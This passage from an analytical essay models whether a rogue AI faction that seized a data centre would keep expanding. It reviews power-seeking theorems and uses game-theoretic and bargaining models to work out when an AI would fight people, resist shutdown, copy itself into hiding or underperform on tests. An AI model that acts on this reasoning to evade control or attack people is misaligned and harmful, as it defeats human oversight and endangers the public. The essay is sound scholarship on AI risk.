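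Turner and colleagues prove that if one state offers a matching version of every future that another offers, it has at least as much power as the other for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if one takes any probabilities for the agent's rewards and shuffles which states the rewards belong to, the state with more options has more power in at least as many of the shuffled versions as the other state does. They also prove that when two moves lead to separate parts of the world, the move towards the part with more options is best for most reward functions, in the same sense.

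Most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, because being off is only one state, while being on usually leads to many. Suppose an agent can either switch off for good or enter a hallway with three rooms, any of which it can stay in forever. The agent is so patient that only where it ends up matters. Four different rewards can be distributed among the three rooms and the off state in 24 ways. In 18 of them, the highest reward is in one of the rooms, so the agent enters the hallway.

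The theorems do not directly cover attacks on people. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also show that seeking power is not always the best choice. In one of their examples, a move to a state with a power of 3/4 is less often the best one than a move to a state with a power of 2/3. The theorems are therefore better evidence that a faction would resist shutdown than that it would want a second data centre.

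The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, doubts that the theorems support even that very well. He imagines replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If real AIs would go there, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they would not, because the states in Dreamland are all much alike, then the number of available states is a poor guide to what AIs will choose.

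The second possibility seems much more likely, which weakens conclusions drawn by counting reward functions. However, an AI that wants to prove theorems still has an ordinary reason to avoid shutdown, because it will probably prove fewer of them if it isn't running.

### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks whether instrumental convergence follows from ignorance about what an AI wants. He imagines a superintelligent agent named Sia whose desires are drawn at random. Each way the world could turn out gets a score for how much Sia would like it. The scores are independent and have the same average, and each is equally likely to fall a given distance above or below it. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected score.

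If Sia has only two options in a single decision, she is equally likely to prefer either, so she has no general tendency to seize a data centre rather than leave it alone. If she has more options, Gallow finds that she is somewhat more likely to choose acts whose results are more certain. She might love or hate a single sure result, whereas the expected score of an act with many possible results tends to be closer to average. A more certain act is therefore more likely to be either her best option or her worst. In one example with three acts, she has a 38% chance of choosing the most certain act and a 29% chance of choosing the least certain.

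Sia also tends to prefer acts that give her more choices later. Suppose she is offered a different prize each day and the game ends when she takes one. She will probably wait on the first day, because her favourite is probably among the later prizes. In many decisions, she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them, since a later self with other desires might choose something she now dislikes.

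None of this amounts to a general desire for resources. Gallow doubts that it makes Sia likely to attack humanity, because the result could depend heavily on how people responded, which would leave a great deal to chance. A preference for more choices is also different from a desire to survive. If the safe option ends the game, while Russian roulette gives Sia another decision if she survives, she is more likely to play roulette. But Gallow proves that when Sia has three options, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one. That is worrying if one of them is a war, although the figure depends on how one divides up the options.

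A random draw is a poor model of a trained AI's goals, as Gallow suggests. He accepts it for the sake of argument, but thinks an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to perform that task than to want something arbitrary. An AI that wants to prove as many theorems as possible prefers worlds where it proves more of them, rather than valuing each world independently, and it usually has more computers in those worlds. Gallow has shown that ignorance about an AI's goals is not enough to predict that it will seek resources. That prediction requires evidence about what goals training produces.

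Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between Gallow's and Bostrom's. He finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but concludes that it may not help much with prediction, because we cannot always tell which of an agent's options offers more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks the idea is more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. That makes sense because an agent that can do almost anything will be well placed to pursue almost any goal. It is much less obvious whether a faction with one data centre would gain the most power from a second building, a secret backup or a powerful ally.

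### Wanting some power and wanting all of it

Thorstad's main objection is that finding power useful is very different from wanting enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Very few people who seek power try to take total control of the world.

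Thorstad argues that the theorems do not close this gap. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent unsurprisingly treats a region badly if it cares nothing about it, just as Thorstad grinds coffee beans without caring about them. But designers could give the human region a high weight, and the theorems provide no reason to think they would fail to. He also objects to predicting behaviour from what most reshuffled rewards favour. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral values of these acts would favour one of the last three, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to harm her.

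The toy world of bits suggests a partial reply. An agent that gives the human region a high weight fills it with whatever the agent values, rather than leaving it to the people who live there. People would be safe only if the agent's idea of a good region were close to their own. The theorems do not show whether developers can achieve that, which Thorstad says is a separate question.

His objections about design and morality are weaker when applied to an AI whose values have already allowed it to attack, but the difference between wanting some power and wanting all of it matters as much as before.

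Carlsmith thinks discussions of instrumental convergence, including some of his own earlier work, have been too vague about what an agent would choose. He gives the example of an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, but she would have to lie, steal and spend the rest of her life on the run. If she failed, the consequences could range from none to prison. Her decision also depends on how much she likes her job. Almost anybody could find a use for $10 million, but that alone is little help in predicting what she will do.

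Suppose she succeeds and then considers a second theft. She no longer has a job to lose, and she has already broken the rules that might have held her back. But she now has $10 million, and the police are looking for her. A faction that has taken one data centre is in a similar position. Its first success could make a second attack more or less attractive, even if more computers would still be useful.

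Power is useful for many goals, but that is enough to predict an attack only when the AI has many easy ways to win. Carlsmith thinks it is disturbingly plausible, but not obvious, that the first superintelligence would be in that position if AI progress were very fast. Other AIs almost as capable would probably exist by then, and people could already have used them to improve computer security and monitor the new system.

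### Whether an AI would want a better successor

A faction might want more computers to improve itself, and self-improvement is on both Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists of convergent aims. But the law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. A more capable successor could threaten the AI that made it, just as a more capable AI could threaten people, because it might have different goals and be better at achieving them.

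An AI could try to give its successor the same goals, but this might be difficult because the AI may have learned to value something other than what its training rewarded, even if it has access to the reward formula. Salib describes an AI that learned to open chests with keys in an environment that always had more chests than keys. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. He also imagines an AI that was trained to make paperclips but came to value bending metal. If it trains a successor with the same rewards, the successor might discover that casting paperclips is more efficient and come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the original AI would consider this outcome a disaster because it values bending metal.

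Whether an AI chooses to improve itself depends on when it becomes able to do so, to recognise the danger, and to make a successor share its goals. Salib expects it to recognise the danger first and to learn to control a successor's goals last. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at about human level, at least if the AIs can influence this. He noted in 2024 that GPT-4 could explain the risks of misaligned AI but did not seem very good at machine-learning research. AI systems have since become much better at such research, so an AI may soon have to decide whether to improve itself.

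Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI would want to design better versions of itself only as far as it could keep them loyal to its own preferences. The main uncertainty is how long it would take to learn to do this. A faction could also risk building a successor before then. If people were about to cut the power, a successor that might share the faction's goals could be better than certain shutdown.

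A faction afraid to train a successor could still use a second data centre to run more copies of itself. Salib thinks copies are less of a solution than they seem, because an AI that wants to bend as much metal as possible itself would see each copy as a competitor. Faster hardware would be safer, but he thinks running much faster might also change what an AI wants. These concerns don't apply to every AI. If all the copies want more theorems proved, no matter which copy proves them, each new computer is useful to all of them.

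An AI might also attack to prevent people from building a more capable one. Salib suggests that AIs might sabotage human research for this reason. A faction with this motive could want control over every leading AI laboratory, even if it had no wish to improve itself and no need for more computers.

### Taking, buying and building

A faction that has seized a data centre already has thousands of computers, but it probably lacks a secure supply of electricity, spare parts and money, as well as people or robots to do repairs. More computers are of little use if it can't power the ones it has, so its next target may be quite different from its first. Instrumental convergence is the idea that resources are generally useful, but a particular faction will value most whatever currently limits it.

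Seizing something also costs more than the effort involved. The faction may lose what it already holds, alert the owners of similar targets and drive away people who might have traded with it. Let V be the value of what it wants, p its chance of seizing it, L what it would lose if it failed, and C the costs that it would pay whether it succeeded or not. The expected gain from an attack is then:

pV − (1 − p)L − C

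Buying the same thing at a price P gives a gain of V − P. Suppose that V is 100, L is 200 and C is 10:

| Chance of success | Expected gain from taking | Highest price worth paying instead |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −30 | 100 |
| 80% | 30 | 70 |
| 95% | 75 | 25 |
| 99% | 87 | 13 |

With a 60% chance of success, the faction would be better off doing nothing than attacking, but it would gain from buying at any price below 100. With a 99% chance, it would pay only slightly more than the costs of any attack. Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly conclude that their agent trades only as long as trade brings in more than force does. In their view, we can reasonably expect cooperation from a machine only if it is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

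In this example, an attack is worthwhile if the chance of success exceeds 70%. If the faction doubled its holdings, so that it would lose 400 if it failed, attacking another target worth 100 would be worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeded 82%. Growth can therefore make a faction more selective about targets of the same value. This effect disappears if the faction's extra strength makes success much more likely, or if it can keep most of its possessions safe from retaliation.

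The faction might also build what it needs. Building requires neither a willing seller nor a victim, but it is usually slow, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a longer plan gives more opportunities for something to go wrong. The faction cannot wait three years for a new power station if soldiers surround the data centre, but it could if nobody knew where it was or if people had decided to leave it alone.

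Buying may be difficult too, because few companies would knowingly supply a faction that had just robbed somebody. The faction might have to use false names or go-betweens, which would raise the price. Taking is most likely to be the best option soon after an open attack, when the faction needs things quickly and has lost its suppliers, but people are also likely to be most alert then.

The faction might seize a power station even if it could buy all its electricity at a good price, because buying would leave it dependent on a supplier that could cut it off. Ending that dependence could be worth more to the faction than the electricity itself.

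## How an initial attack changes the danger of stopping

An AI that attacks openly can no longer pass for harmless. Before the attack, the owner of the data centre it runs in may have had no particular reason to switch it off. Afterwards the owner, the police and probably the army will want to, even if the AI takes nothing more. An AI that needs only the computers in one building might therefore attack again to keep people from taking the building back.

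People may want to shut down a misaligned AI even if it has done nothing wrong. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that under current law an AI belongs to the company that made it. A system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is worth much less to it than one whose goals overlap by 80%, so the company has a strong incentive to switch off or reprogram the first. The AI has an incentive to resist, and its resistance gives people, eventually including governments, a reason to try harder to stop it. An open attack abruptly escalates this conflict on both sides.

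### What stopping is worth

Saklakov's model makes it possible to put numbers on this. Time passes in steps, and the AI earns a reward r in each step that it is running. It discounts the future by a factor γ per step. As long as people control the AI, there is a probability p in each step that they will switch it off for good. If it submits, it has a probability of (1 − p)ᵗ of still running after t steps, so it can expect a total of:

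r + γ(1 − p)r + γ²(1 − p)²r + … = r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

If the AI confronts people instead, it pays a one-off cost C and misses one step's reward, but nobody can ever shut it down again:

γr + γ²r + γ³r + … − C = γr / (1 − γ) − C

With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and p = 1%, submitting is worth about 50, and a confrontation would be worth 99 if C were zero. The AI therefore fights if C is less than about 49, which means it would give up the reward from nearly 49 steps of work to be safe.

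In this model, the AI gets the same r per step whether or not it takes control. Taking control makes it safe but doesn't give it more computers or faster progress. The model therefore fits an AI with a satiable goal, such as keeping one small program running, at least as well as an AI that wants the whole universe. It doesn't fit an AI that has finished its task and doesn't fear that anyone will undo the result, because that AI loses nothing by being turned off.

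Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds. The following extension, which is not in the original paper, gives the AI a probability q of success. If it fails, people shut it down and it earns nothing more, and it pays C whether it wins or loses. Fighting is then worth qγr/(1 − γ) − C, which is more than stopping is worth if:

q > [r / (1 − γ(1 − p)) + C] × (1 − γ) / (γr)

With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and C = 10, the results are:

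| Chance of shutdown per step if the AI stops | Value of stopping | Chance of success needed to fight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.0 | no chance is high enough |
| 1% | 50.3 | 61% |
| 5% | 16.8 | 27% |
| 20% | 4.8 | 15% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 11% |

Suppose that p was 1% before the initial attack and is 20% afterwards. An AI that would have needed a 61% chance of winning to prefer fighting to stopping now needs only 15%, because stopping has lost about nine-tenths of its value. The AI wants the same things as before and may be no better at fighting.

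In this example, even an AI that is certain to be shut down by the next step needs an 11% chance of winning to justify fighting, because it spends C even if it loses. That threshold may be too high. If C consists of machines and money that the AI would lose anyway when people shut it down, spending C matters only if the AI wins. The thresholds for p = 1% and p = 20% then fall to 56% and 5%, and an AI facing certain shutdown fights if its chance of winning is slightly more than 1%.

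### Attacks that do not raise the danger

If nobody notices the initial attack, p stays at 1% and the AI still needs a 61% chance of winning. But suppose there is a 2% chance in each step that people find out about the attack, and that p then rises to 20%. Stopping is then worth about 28 instead of 50, and the AI needs only a 38% chance of winning.

But the AI could wait and fight only if people discovered what it had done. If its chance of winning is 38% whenever it fights, this plan is worth about 39, compared with 28 for fighting at once. A hidden faction has a good reason to attack early only if discovery would greatly reduce its chances, for example because people would then guard every other data centre.

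An attack can also reduce the danger to the AI by disabling the people who would have shut it down. If p falls to 0.1%, stopping is worth 91. Even a fight the AI was certain to win would be worth only 89, so the AI has no safety reason to keep fighting.

A temporary advantage makes stopping only a little more attractive. Suppose the pursuers can do nothing for ten steps, after which p rises to 20%. Stopping is then worth about 14, and the faction needs a 24% chance of winning to make continuing worthwhile, not much more than the 15% it would need without the delay. Its enemies are also probably weakest during those ten steps. An initial attack that hurts people badly without defeating them could therefore be a strong reason for a second.

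Some factions might be able to hide. Suppose one tries to move copies of itself to computers where people are unlikely to look, with a 50% chance of success, and that p is only 0.2% if it gets away. The attempt is worth about 42, so the faction would need a 52% chance of winning to prefer a fight. If staying hidden halved the work it could do, hiding would be worth about 21 and the threshold would be 31%. But the copies would usually need somebody else's computers, so a faction in hiding may still be expanding. When its attacks end, people could wrongly conclude that it has stopped expanding too.

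An impatient AI may not fight even to save itself. If γ is 0.9, permanent safety is worth at most 9, which is less than a C of 10, so the AI does not fight even if people are certain to switch it off by the next step. Saklakov calculates that at a shutdown risk of 10% per step, such an AI would fight for a guaranteed victory only if C were no more than about 3.7. An AI with a γ of 0.5 would not fight at a risk of 50% even if C were zero, because it would rather collect its reward for the present step.

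The AI also needs less patience to fight when shutdown is more likely. When C is zero, it fights if γ is greater than (1 − √p)/(1 − p). This threshold is 0.91 at a shutdown risk of 1% and 0.69 at 20%. An AI that was too short-sighted to start a conflict could therefore be patient enough to continue one.

### The security dilemma

The model treats p as given, but people choose how hard to try to shut the AI down, based partly on what they think it will do. This can create a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions alarm the other. Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that this happens between states even when all of them would be content to keep what they have.

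One of Jervis's examples is France in 1799. Its government sought no new conquests and wanted only to protect the gains of the Revolution, but believed it could do so only by attacking and breaking up the coalition against it. Jervis remarks that France's wish to be left in peace did not matter to the surrounding states.

Expansion can also create new things to defend. Once Britain held India, it had to worry about Russian advances in Central Asia and about the sea routes past South Africa and, later, through Egypt. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every few years he found a new region Britain had to guard because it supposedly protected the gateways to India, and that the gateways kept getting further from India. Similarly, a faction that seized a power station to protect its data centre might then have to protect the gas pipeline supplying the station.

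Jervis argues that the security dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and defensive preparations look the same as offensive ones. In 1914 the European powers believed that the army that moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation, so each had a reason to strike first. Nobody expected this advantage at sea, because mines, submarines and coastal fortifications protected a fleet in harbour, and each navy prepared to defend itself. The armies had already attacked by the time trench warfare proved them wrong about war on land.

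It is hard to say whether attack or defence would have the advantage in a war with an AI faction, because an AI running in a building with a known address would be easy to attack, but copies scattered across the internet could be very hard to find. The difficulty of telling defensive moves from offensive ones looks like a worse problem. Copying itself is an obvious way for an AI to survive losing its building, but people could not easily tell whether a copy was a backup or a base for the next attack.

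Vulnerability also matters, because a state that could survive a surprise attack can wait to see what others do, while a fragile one may have to act on the first ambiguous sign of danger. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could ignore most disturbances on the Continent because it was an island. Austria had strong powers on every side and claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' internal affairs. A faction with all its machines in one building is more like Austria. Backups in several countries would let it be more patient, although Jervis warns that a state nobody can hurt also has a secure base from which to exploit others.

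### Trust and pre-emption

Saklakov models the relationship between people and an AI as a simple game. People either trust the AI or pre-empt it by trying to shut it down first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. Both sides do well if people trust an AI that cooperates. If they trust one that fights, it takes over, which is a catastrophe for them. If they pre-empt an AI that would have cooperated, it gets nothing and they lose the benefits of its work. If both attack, both suffer heavy losses, but people still do better than if they had trusted the AI.

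In a Nash equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium if the AI would be worse off fighting people who trusted it. Saklakov argues that if the AI would gain or break even, people will expect it to betray them and will act first, so it has no reason to hold back.

Fighting can break out even when the AI would be worse off for breaking the peace. Saklakov describes the game as having two equilibria, one peaceful and one in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. After an initial attack, people have good evidence that the AI is willing to fight, and the AI knows this. Even a faction that wanted no further gains could find it hard to return to the peaceful equilibrium.

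Salib and Goldstein are more pessimistic. They model the default relationship between people and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma, in which, whatever one side does, the other does better by attacking, although both would be better off with peace. Reassurance can help when both sides would attack only out of fear, but it cannot solve a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

The better game for describing the situation depends on what the faction wants. If the AI in the extended model could be certain that nobody would ever shut it down, stopping would be worth 100 to it and even a guaranteed victory only 89, so it would keep the peace with people it trusted. An AI that also wanted those people's resources might attack them anyway.

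Saklakov keeps the AI's incentive to fight fixed in his game, but notes that it would grow if the AI expected an attack. Human countermeasures can therefore cause the escalation they are meant to prevent. Suppose a faction thinks it has a 30% chance of winning. When p is 1%, it stops, because it would need a 61% chance to justify attacking. People then surround the building and prepare to cut the power, which raises p to 5%. The faction now needs only a 27% chance, so it attacks.

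Securing all the other data centres instead might have worked. If that had reduced the faction's chance of winning to 10%, fighting would not have been worthwhile at any value of p in the table. Fixing security flaws elsewhere makes the faction's next attack harder without bringing the faction much closer to being shut down, and it would be hard to mistake for preparations for an assault. But it might not fully reassure the faction. Jervis notes that statesmen commonly believe a rival that feels secure will become bolder, and a faction could expect the same of people who no longer feared it.

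People might still be right to try to shut the faction down. If they can cut the power before it has time to react, it can't fight back. Preparing slowly and in plain view is more dangerous, because the faction would know what is coming and have time to respond.

### Fear of a rival

An AI that had beaten everyone who could switch it off might still treat people as a threat because they could build a rival. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares expects that killing people would be easier than building all the AI's infrastructure to withstand any future superintelligence. He also expects it to be easier than monitoring people well enough to catch every attempt to build one when they are doing their best to avoid detection.

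One commenter objects that this motive is strong only for weak AIs. A weak AI might threaten or kill many people to win a conflict, or because it could find no other way to be sure they were harmless. But the commenter estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to much less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter adds that assigning several superintelligent police to every human would take few resources.

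The objection is persuasive about killing but much less so about expansion. If a very powerful AI can supervise people with almost no effort, even a faint wish to keep them alive could outweigh the resources it would save by killing them. But an AI that has police watching every person on Earth has already taken control of the world, and the easier this is, the less reason the AI has to tolerate any risk from people. In his reply, Soares says he doesn't expect long fights over resources, and traces the disagreement to the question of how hard it would be for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage.

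### How the safety motive changes with power

The weakest AI factions have the most to fear from people but are the least able to do anything about it. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that AIs that might be able to threaten humanity, but could not be confident of succeeding, are less dangerous than the analysis of very powerful AIs suggests, because a lower chance of success also gives them less reason to fight rather than cooperate. Salib and Goldstein still consider AIs of "moderate power" the most important for strategy, meaning those with roughly human-level ability, within a wide margin in both directions.

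These invented cases use the extended model, again with r = 1 and γ = 0.99. The last column shows how much the AI gains by fighting purely for its own safety.

| Faction | Chance of winning | Chance of shutdown per step if it stops | Cost of fighting | Gain from fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 50% | 10 | −7 |
| Middling | 50% | 10% | 10 | 30 |
| Strong and well protected | 99% | 0.1% | 1 | 6 |
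| Strong but exposed | 99% | 10% | 1 | 88 |

The first three rows support the view that the safety motive peaks at moderate power. The well-protected faction still gains 6 by fighting, but a mild dislike of hurting people or a little profitable trade could easily outweigh that. The last row is an exception, because an AI running on its developer's own servers might be able to defeat everyone if it acted now, yet be easy to switch off if it did not. The motive is therefore strongest in an AI that can probably win but is in danger while it waits, which could be true of a very capable system as well as a moderately capable one.

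The threat of a rival superintelligence could put a strong faction in this position, because its safety would depend on what people built next as well as on what they could do today. If the faction could watch the few places able to build such a system, its situation would again be close to the third row. Shulman's argument also depends on what the AI can expect to gain from cooperation. An AI that people still trust may expect to gain a lot, but an attack could destroy most of those gains.

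### Deterrence

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper about the race to build human-level AI, gives a formula for nuclear deterrence as a contrast. Let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of striking. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than:

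V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose that I is 10 and π, the chance that a first strike succeeds, is 80%. If retaliation would do damage of 100, the prize must be worth more than 37.5 to justify attacking. If it would do damage of 1,000, the prize must be worth more than 262.5. If the enemy also hides its weapons well enough to cut π to 10%, the prize must be worth more than 9,100. Deterrence of this kind depends on weapons that survive the first strike, so it would do little to deter a faction that could disarm everyone at once.

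The formula also assumes that a state that waits will survive. After an initial attack, a faction may expect people to destroy it whether or not it attacks again. Salib and Goldstein argue that sanctions do little to deter AIs that already expect people to turn them off.

In the extended model, a faction with a 50% chance of winning and a 20% risk of shutdown per step has an expected value of 39.5 from fighting and 4.8 from stopping. To deter it, people would have to make failure about 69 units worse than shutdown alone. They might threaten to destroy something the AI wants to survive its shutdown, such as its paperclips or copies of itself elsewhere. This wouldn't deter an AI that values only its own continued operation, because shutdown already takes away everything it values.

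People can also influence the faction's decision by making it safer to stop. If the faction has a 50% chance of winning, it stops when p is below about 1.5%. With a 20% chance, it stops when p is below about 9%, and with a 10% chance it never fights. Better defences therefore reduce how much safety people have to offer, but people may still have to offer some. A threat to bomb the data centre after a second attack works only if the faction believes that people won't bomb it anyway. The faction might doubt this even during a ceasefire, if it thought people were using the time to grow stronger. People may also find it hard to promise safety to an AI that still occupies a building it seized.

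## Why the two sides might fail to agree on an end to the fighting

Even if the AI faction is afraid to stop fighting and people are afraid to let it stop, both could gain from a deal, because war destroys some of what they are fighting over. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist explanations for war* that, under very broad conditions, two rational states would both prefer some settlement to a destructive and risky war. If the same is true of people and an AI faction, conflicting goals alone would not explain why they keep fighting.

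### The bargaining range

Suppose that two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, the winner takes everything, and the war destroys a fraction d of the prize. War is then worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. In terms of A's share, it runs:

from p(1 − d) to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

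In Goldstein's example, A has a 50% chance of winning (p = 0.5) and war destroys 20% of what is at stake (d = 0.2). War is then worth 0.4 to each side, so both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. (His paper gives the upper end as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is what war is worth to B, and the most B would concede is 1 minus that amount.) If A's chance of winning falls to 30%, the range runs from 0.24 to 0.44. In both cases the width of the range is 0.2, the share the war would destroy, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

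Suppose an AI faction has a 30% chance of winning a war. If the data centre it has seized amounts to 0.1 of everything in dispute, it would rather fight than keep only that, but people could offer it a third of the total and both sides would be better off than in a war. If it already holds 0.35, neither side gains by fighting, and the conflict could end without a formal agreement. If it holds 0.6, people would rather fight, because they expect 0.56 from war and have only 0.4. A faction that wants to be left alone could therefore make its position worse by taking too much.

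Fearon finds essentially two reasons why rational states might fight. They may disagree about who would win, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. The second reason is a commitment problem, and Goldstein discusses two kinds that he thinks are especially likely between people and AIs.

### Disagreement about strength

Suppose again that war destroys 20% of the prize. The faction thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, but people put its chance at 20%. The faction expects 0.48 of the prize from war, so it will not accept less. People expect 0.64, so they will not concede more than 0.36, and no deal is acceptable to both. With this level of destruction, bargaining fails whenever the faction's estimate of its own chance is more than 25 percentage points above people's estimate.

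Goldstein argues that the winner of a war between people and AIs would be hard to predict. Nobody has ever fought one, and much of it might take place inside computer networks. Biological and chemical weapons might not harm an AI, and an AI could make decisions far faster than people can. The two sides could be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. But each has a reason to bluff, and Goldstein expects AIs to analyse evidence differently from people. He also thinks people who regard AIs as mere tools may put their own chance of victory at 100%.

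War can break out even if the only thing people don't know is how strong the faction is. Suppose the faction is either weak, with a 20% chance of winning, or strong, with a 70% chance, and only the faction knows which. People can make one offer. An offer of 0.56 satisfies either kind of faction and leaves people with 0.44. An offer of 0.16 satisfies only a weak faction, so people get 0.84 if the faction is weak and a war worth 0.24 to them if it is strong. The low offer is better for people on average if they think there is a more than one-third chance that the faction is weak, so they may knowingly accept a large risk of war.

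Baliga and Sjöström (2024) explain in *Causes of War* why better negotiations might not solve this. If the sides are unsure only about how much each minds fighting, a mediator can propose a division in proportion to their strength, and both will accept it. If they are unsure about each other's strength, and the uncertainty is large compared with the losses a war would cause, no way of negotiating can guarantee peace. A strong faction will insist on a large share, but if people gave one to every faction that claimed to be strong, weak factions would make the same claim. People can therefore believe the claim only if making it carries some risk of war.

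The faction could try to prove its strength, but doing so might weaken it. If it shows that it can break into a power company's control system, the company learns what to repair. An AI may also have spent years hiding what it can do. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a case in which people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If hiding takes little effort and is hard enough to detect, and highly capable AIs are not too common, all of them do worse on tests than they could, whatever their goals. People would then begin negotiations with test results that understated the faction's strength.

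### What the initial attack reveals

Battles can provide evidence in place of tests. Baliga and Sjöström describe how events in a war can bring the two sides' beliefs close enough to make a deal possible. An initial attack might therefore make a settlement easier to reach.

How much people learn about the faction's strength from a successful attack depends on the target. Suppose they think the faction is equally likely to be weak or strong, and that a weak faction would succeed in seizing a lightly defended data centre 80% of the time and a strong one 95% of the time. A successful seizure would raise the probability that the faction is strong only from 50% to 54%. Breaking into a military network, where a weak faction would succeed 10% of the time and a strong one 70%, would raise it to about 88%. A strong faction that had started with an easy target would therefore have a reason to attack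 a harder one, even if it had no use for what it captured, because success would lead people to offer it better terms.

It is unclear how long this process would last. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that disagreements about strength are often a poor explanation for long wars. However, Baliga and Sjöström describe more recent models in which such disagreements can cause long wars. If people offered generous terms after a single battle, a weak faction could get those terms just by surviving it. People may therefore fight on until a weak faction would probably have collapsed. Evidence about an AI faction's strength could also go out of date, because a faction that was weak last month may have since improved its software or copied itself.

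An attack also reveals something about intentions. In one model that Baliga and Sjöström discuss, a country threatens to resist any challenge by force, so only an unusually aggressive opponent would challenge it. If one does, the country concludes that war will come sooner or later and prefers to fight before its opponent gets stronger. Seizing a lightly defended data centre would probably have a similar effect, because it is quite good evidence of hostility, even though it is poor evidence of strength. The faction may have attacked only because it expected people to switch it off, but people could not easily distinguish that motive from a wish to conquer them.

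### Power shifts and preventive war

Two sides that agree about their strength may still fight if that strength is about to change. A side that expects to be weaker later may start a war now, which is called a preventive war. Suppose people and an AI divide a prize worth 1 in each of two rounds. If they fight in the first round, the winner takes the whole prize in both rounds. The AI has a 20% chance of winning in the first round and will have a 90% chance in the second, and war destroys 10% of whatever is at stake.

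If people fight at once, they can expect 0.8 × 0.9 in each round. If they wait, the most they can get in the first round is the whole prize. In the second, the AI can get 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 by fighting, so it will leave people no more than 0.19:

Fighting now: 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.44  
Waiting: 1 + 0.19 = 1.19

People fight, even though the AI is willing to concede everything in the first round. The war is wasteful because both sides would prefer a deal that gave the AI nothing in the first round and 0.5 in the second. The AI would get more than the 0.36 that war is worth to it, and people would get 1.5. But the AI could get at least 0.81 in the second round, so people have no reason to believe it would settle for 0.5.

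A smaller shift would not cause a war. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 60%, people could get up to 1.46 by waiting, slightly more than by fighting. Preventive war is also less attractive if the AI is already strong. If its chance in the first round is more than about 39%, people do better by accepting the whole prize for one round than by fighting, even if the AI is certain to win any later war. The danger of preventive war is therefore greatest when the AI is weak but about to become much stronger.

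A side has more to lose by waiting when there are more rounds. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if the rounds go on forever and war causes a fixed loss, sufficiently patient players cannot avoid war when there is any lasting shift in power, because one round's concessions are trivial compared with what is at stake in all the later rounds.

Goldstein expects AIs to keep gaining power as developers train them with more data and computing power and as AIs help to improve AIs. He expects some abilities to appear suddenly. Sudden gains are especially dangerous because they give the two sides fewer chances to adjust their bargain. He cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an attempt to prevent such a gain. An AI that expected a similar attack would have a reason to strike first. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that an advantage from striking first works like a large, rapid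 shift in power, because a side that holds back lets its opponent take the advantage.

### When the faction is getting weaker

After an initial attack, however, the faction could be the side losing power. People might need weeks to secure other data centres, cut off the faction's suppliers and bring in troops. If the faction had an 80% chance of winning now but only a 10% chance once people were ready, it would face the same choice as the people in the example. Fighting would be worth 1.44 to the faction and waiting would be worth at most 1.19, so it would keep attacking.

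If the faction has a 40% chance of winning now and a 10% chance later, fighting is worth only 0.72 to it. It might stop if people let it have at least 0.53 of the prize in the first round. People would also gain, since they could take most of the prize back in the second round. But a government might find it very hard to hand over half of what a faction was demanding just after the faction had robbed it.

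Rebels in civil wars often face a similar problem. Baliga and Sjöström note that rebels may refuse even a generous offer from a temporarily weak government, because they expect it to break its word once it recovers. They may also refuse a ceasefire, since the government could use it to regroup. States at war with each other can use a ceasefire this way too. In 1847 American troops paused their advance on Mexico City for peace talks, and the Mexican army used the time to reorganise.

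A settlement of a civil war usually requires the rebels to disarm, which makes them weaker still. People would probably demand something similar from an AI faction, such as a switch that could turn it off. Goldstein thinks compromise would be unusually difficult here because the switch changes the balance of power. The faction could also demand the right to improve itself, and even a limited right would add to its power. There may be no obvious way to divide such things. The sides could toss a coin, but that works only if the loser respects the result. Powell concludes that disputes over things nobody can divide are also commitment problems.

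### Concessions that make a faction stronger

If people give the faction computers or electricity in exchange for peace, it could use them to fight. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave him alone.

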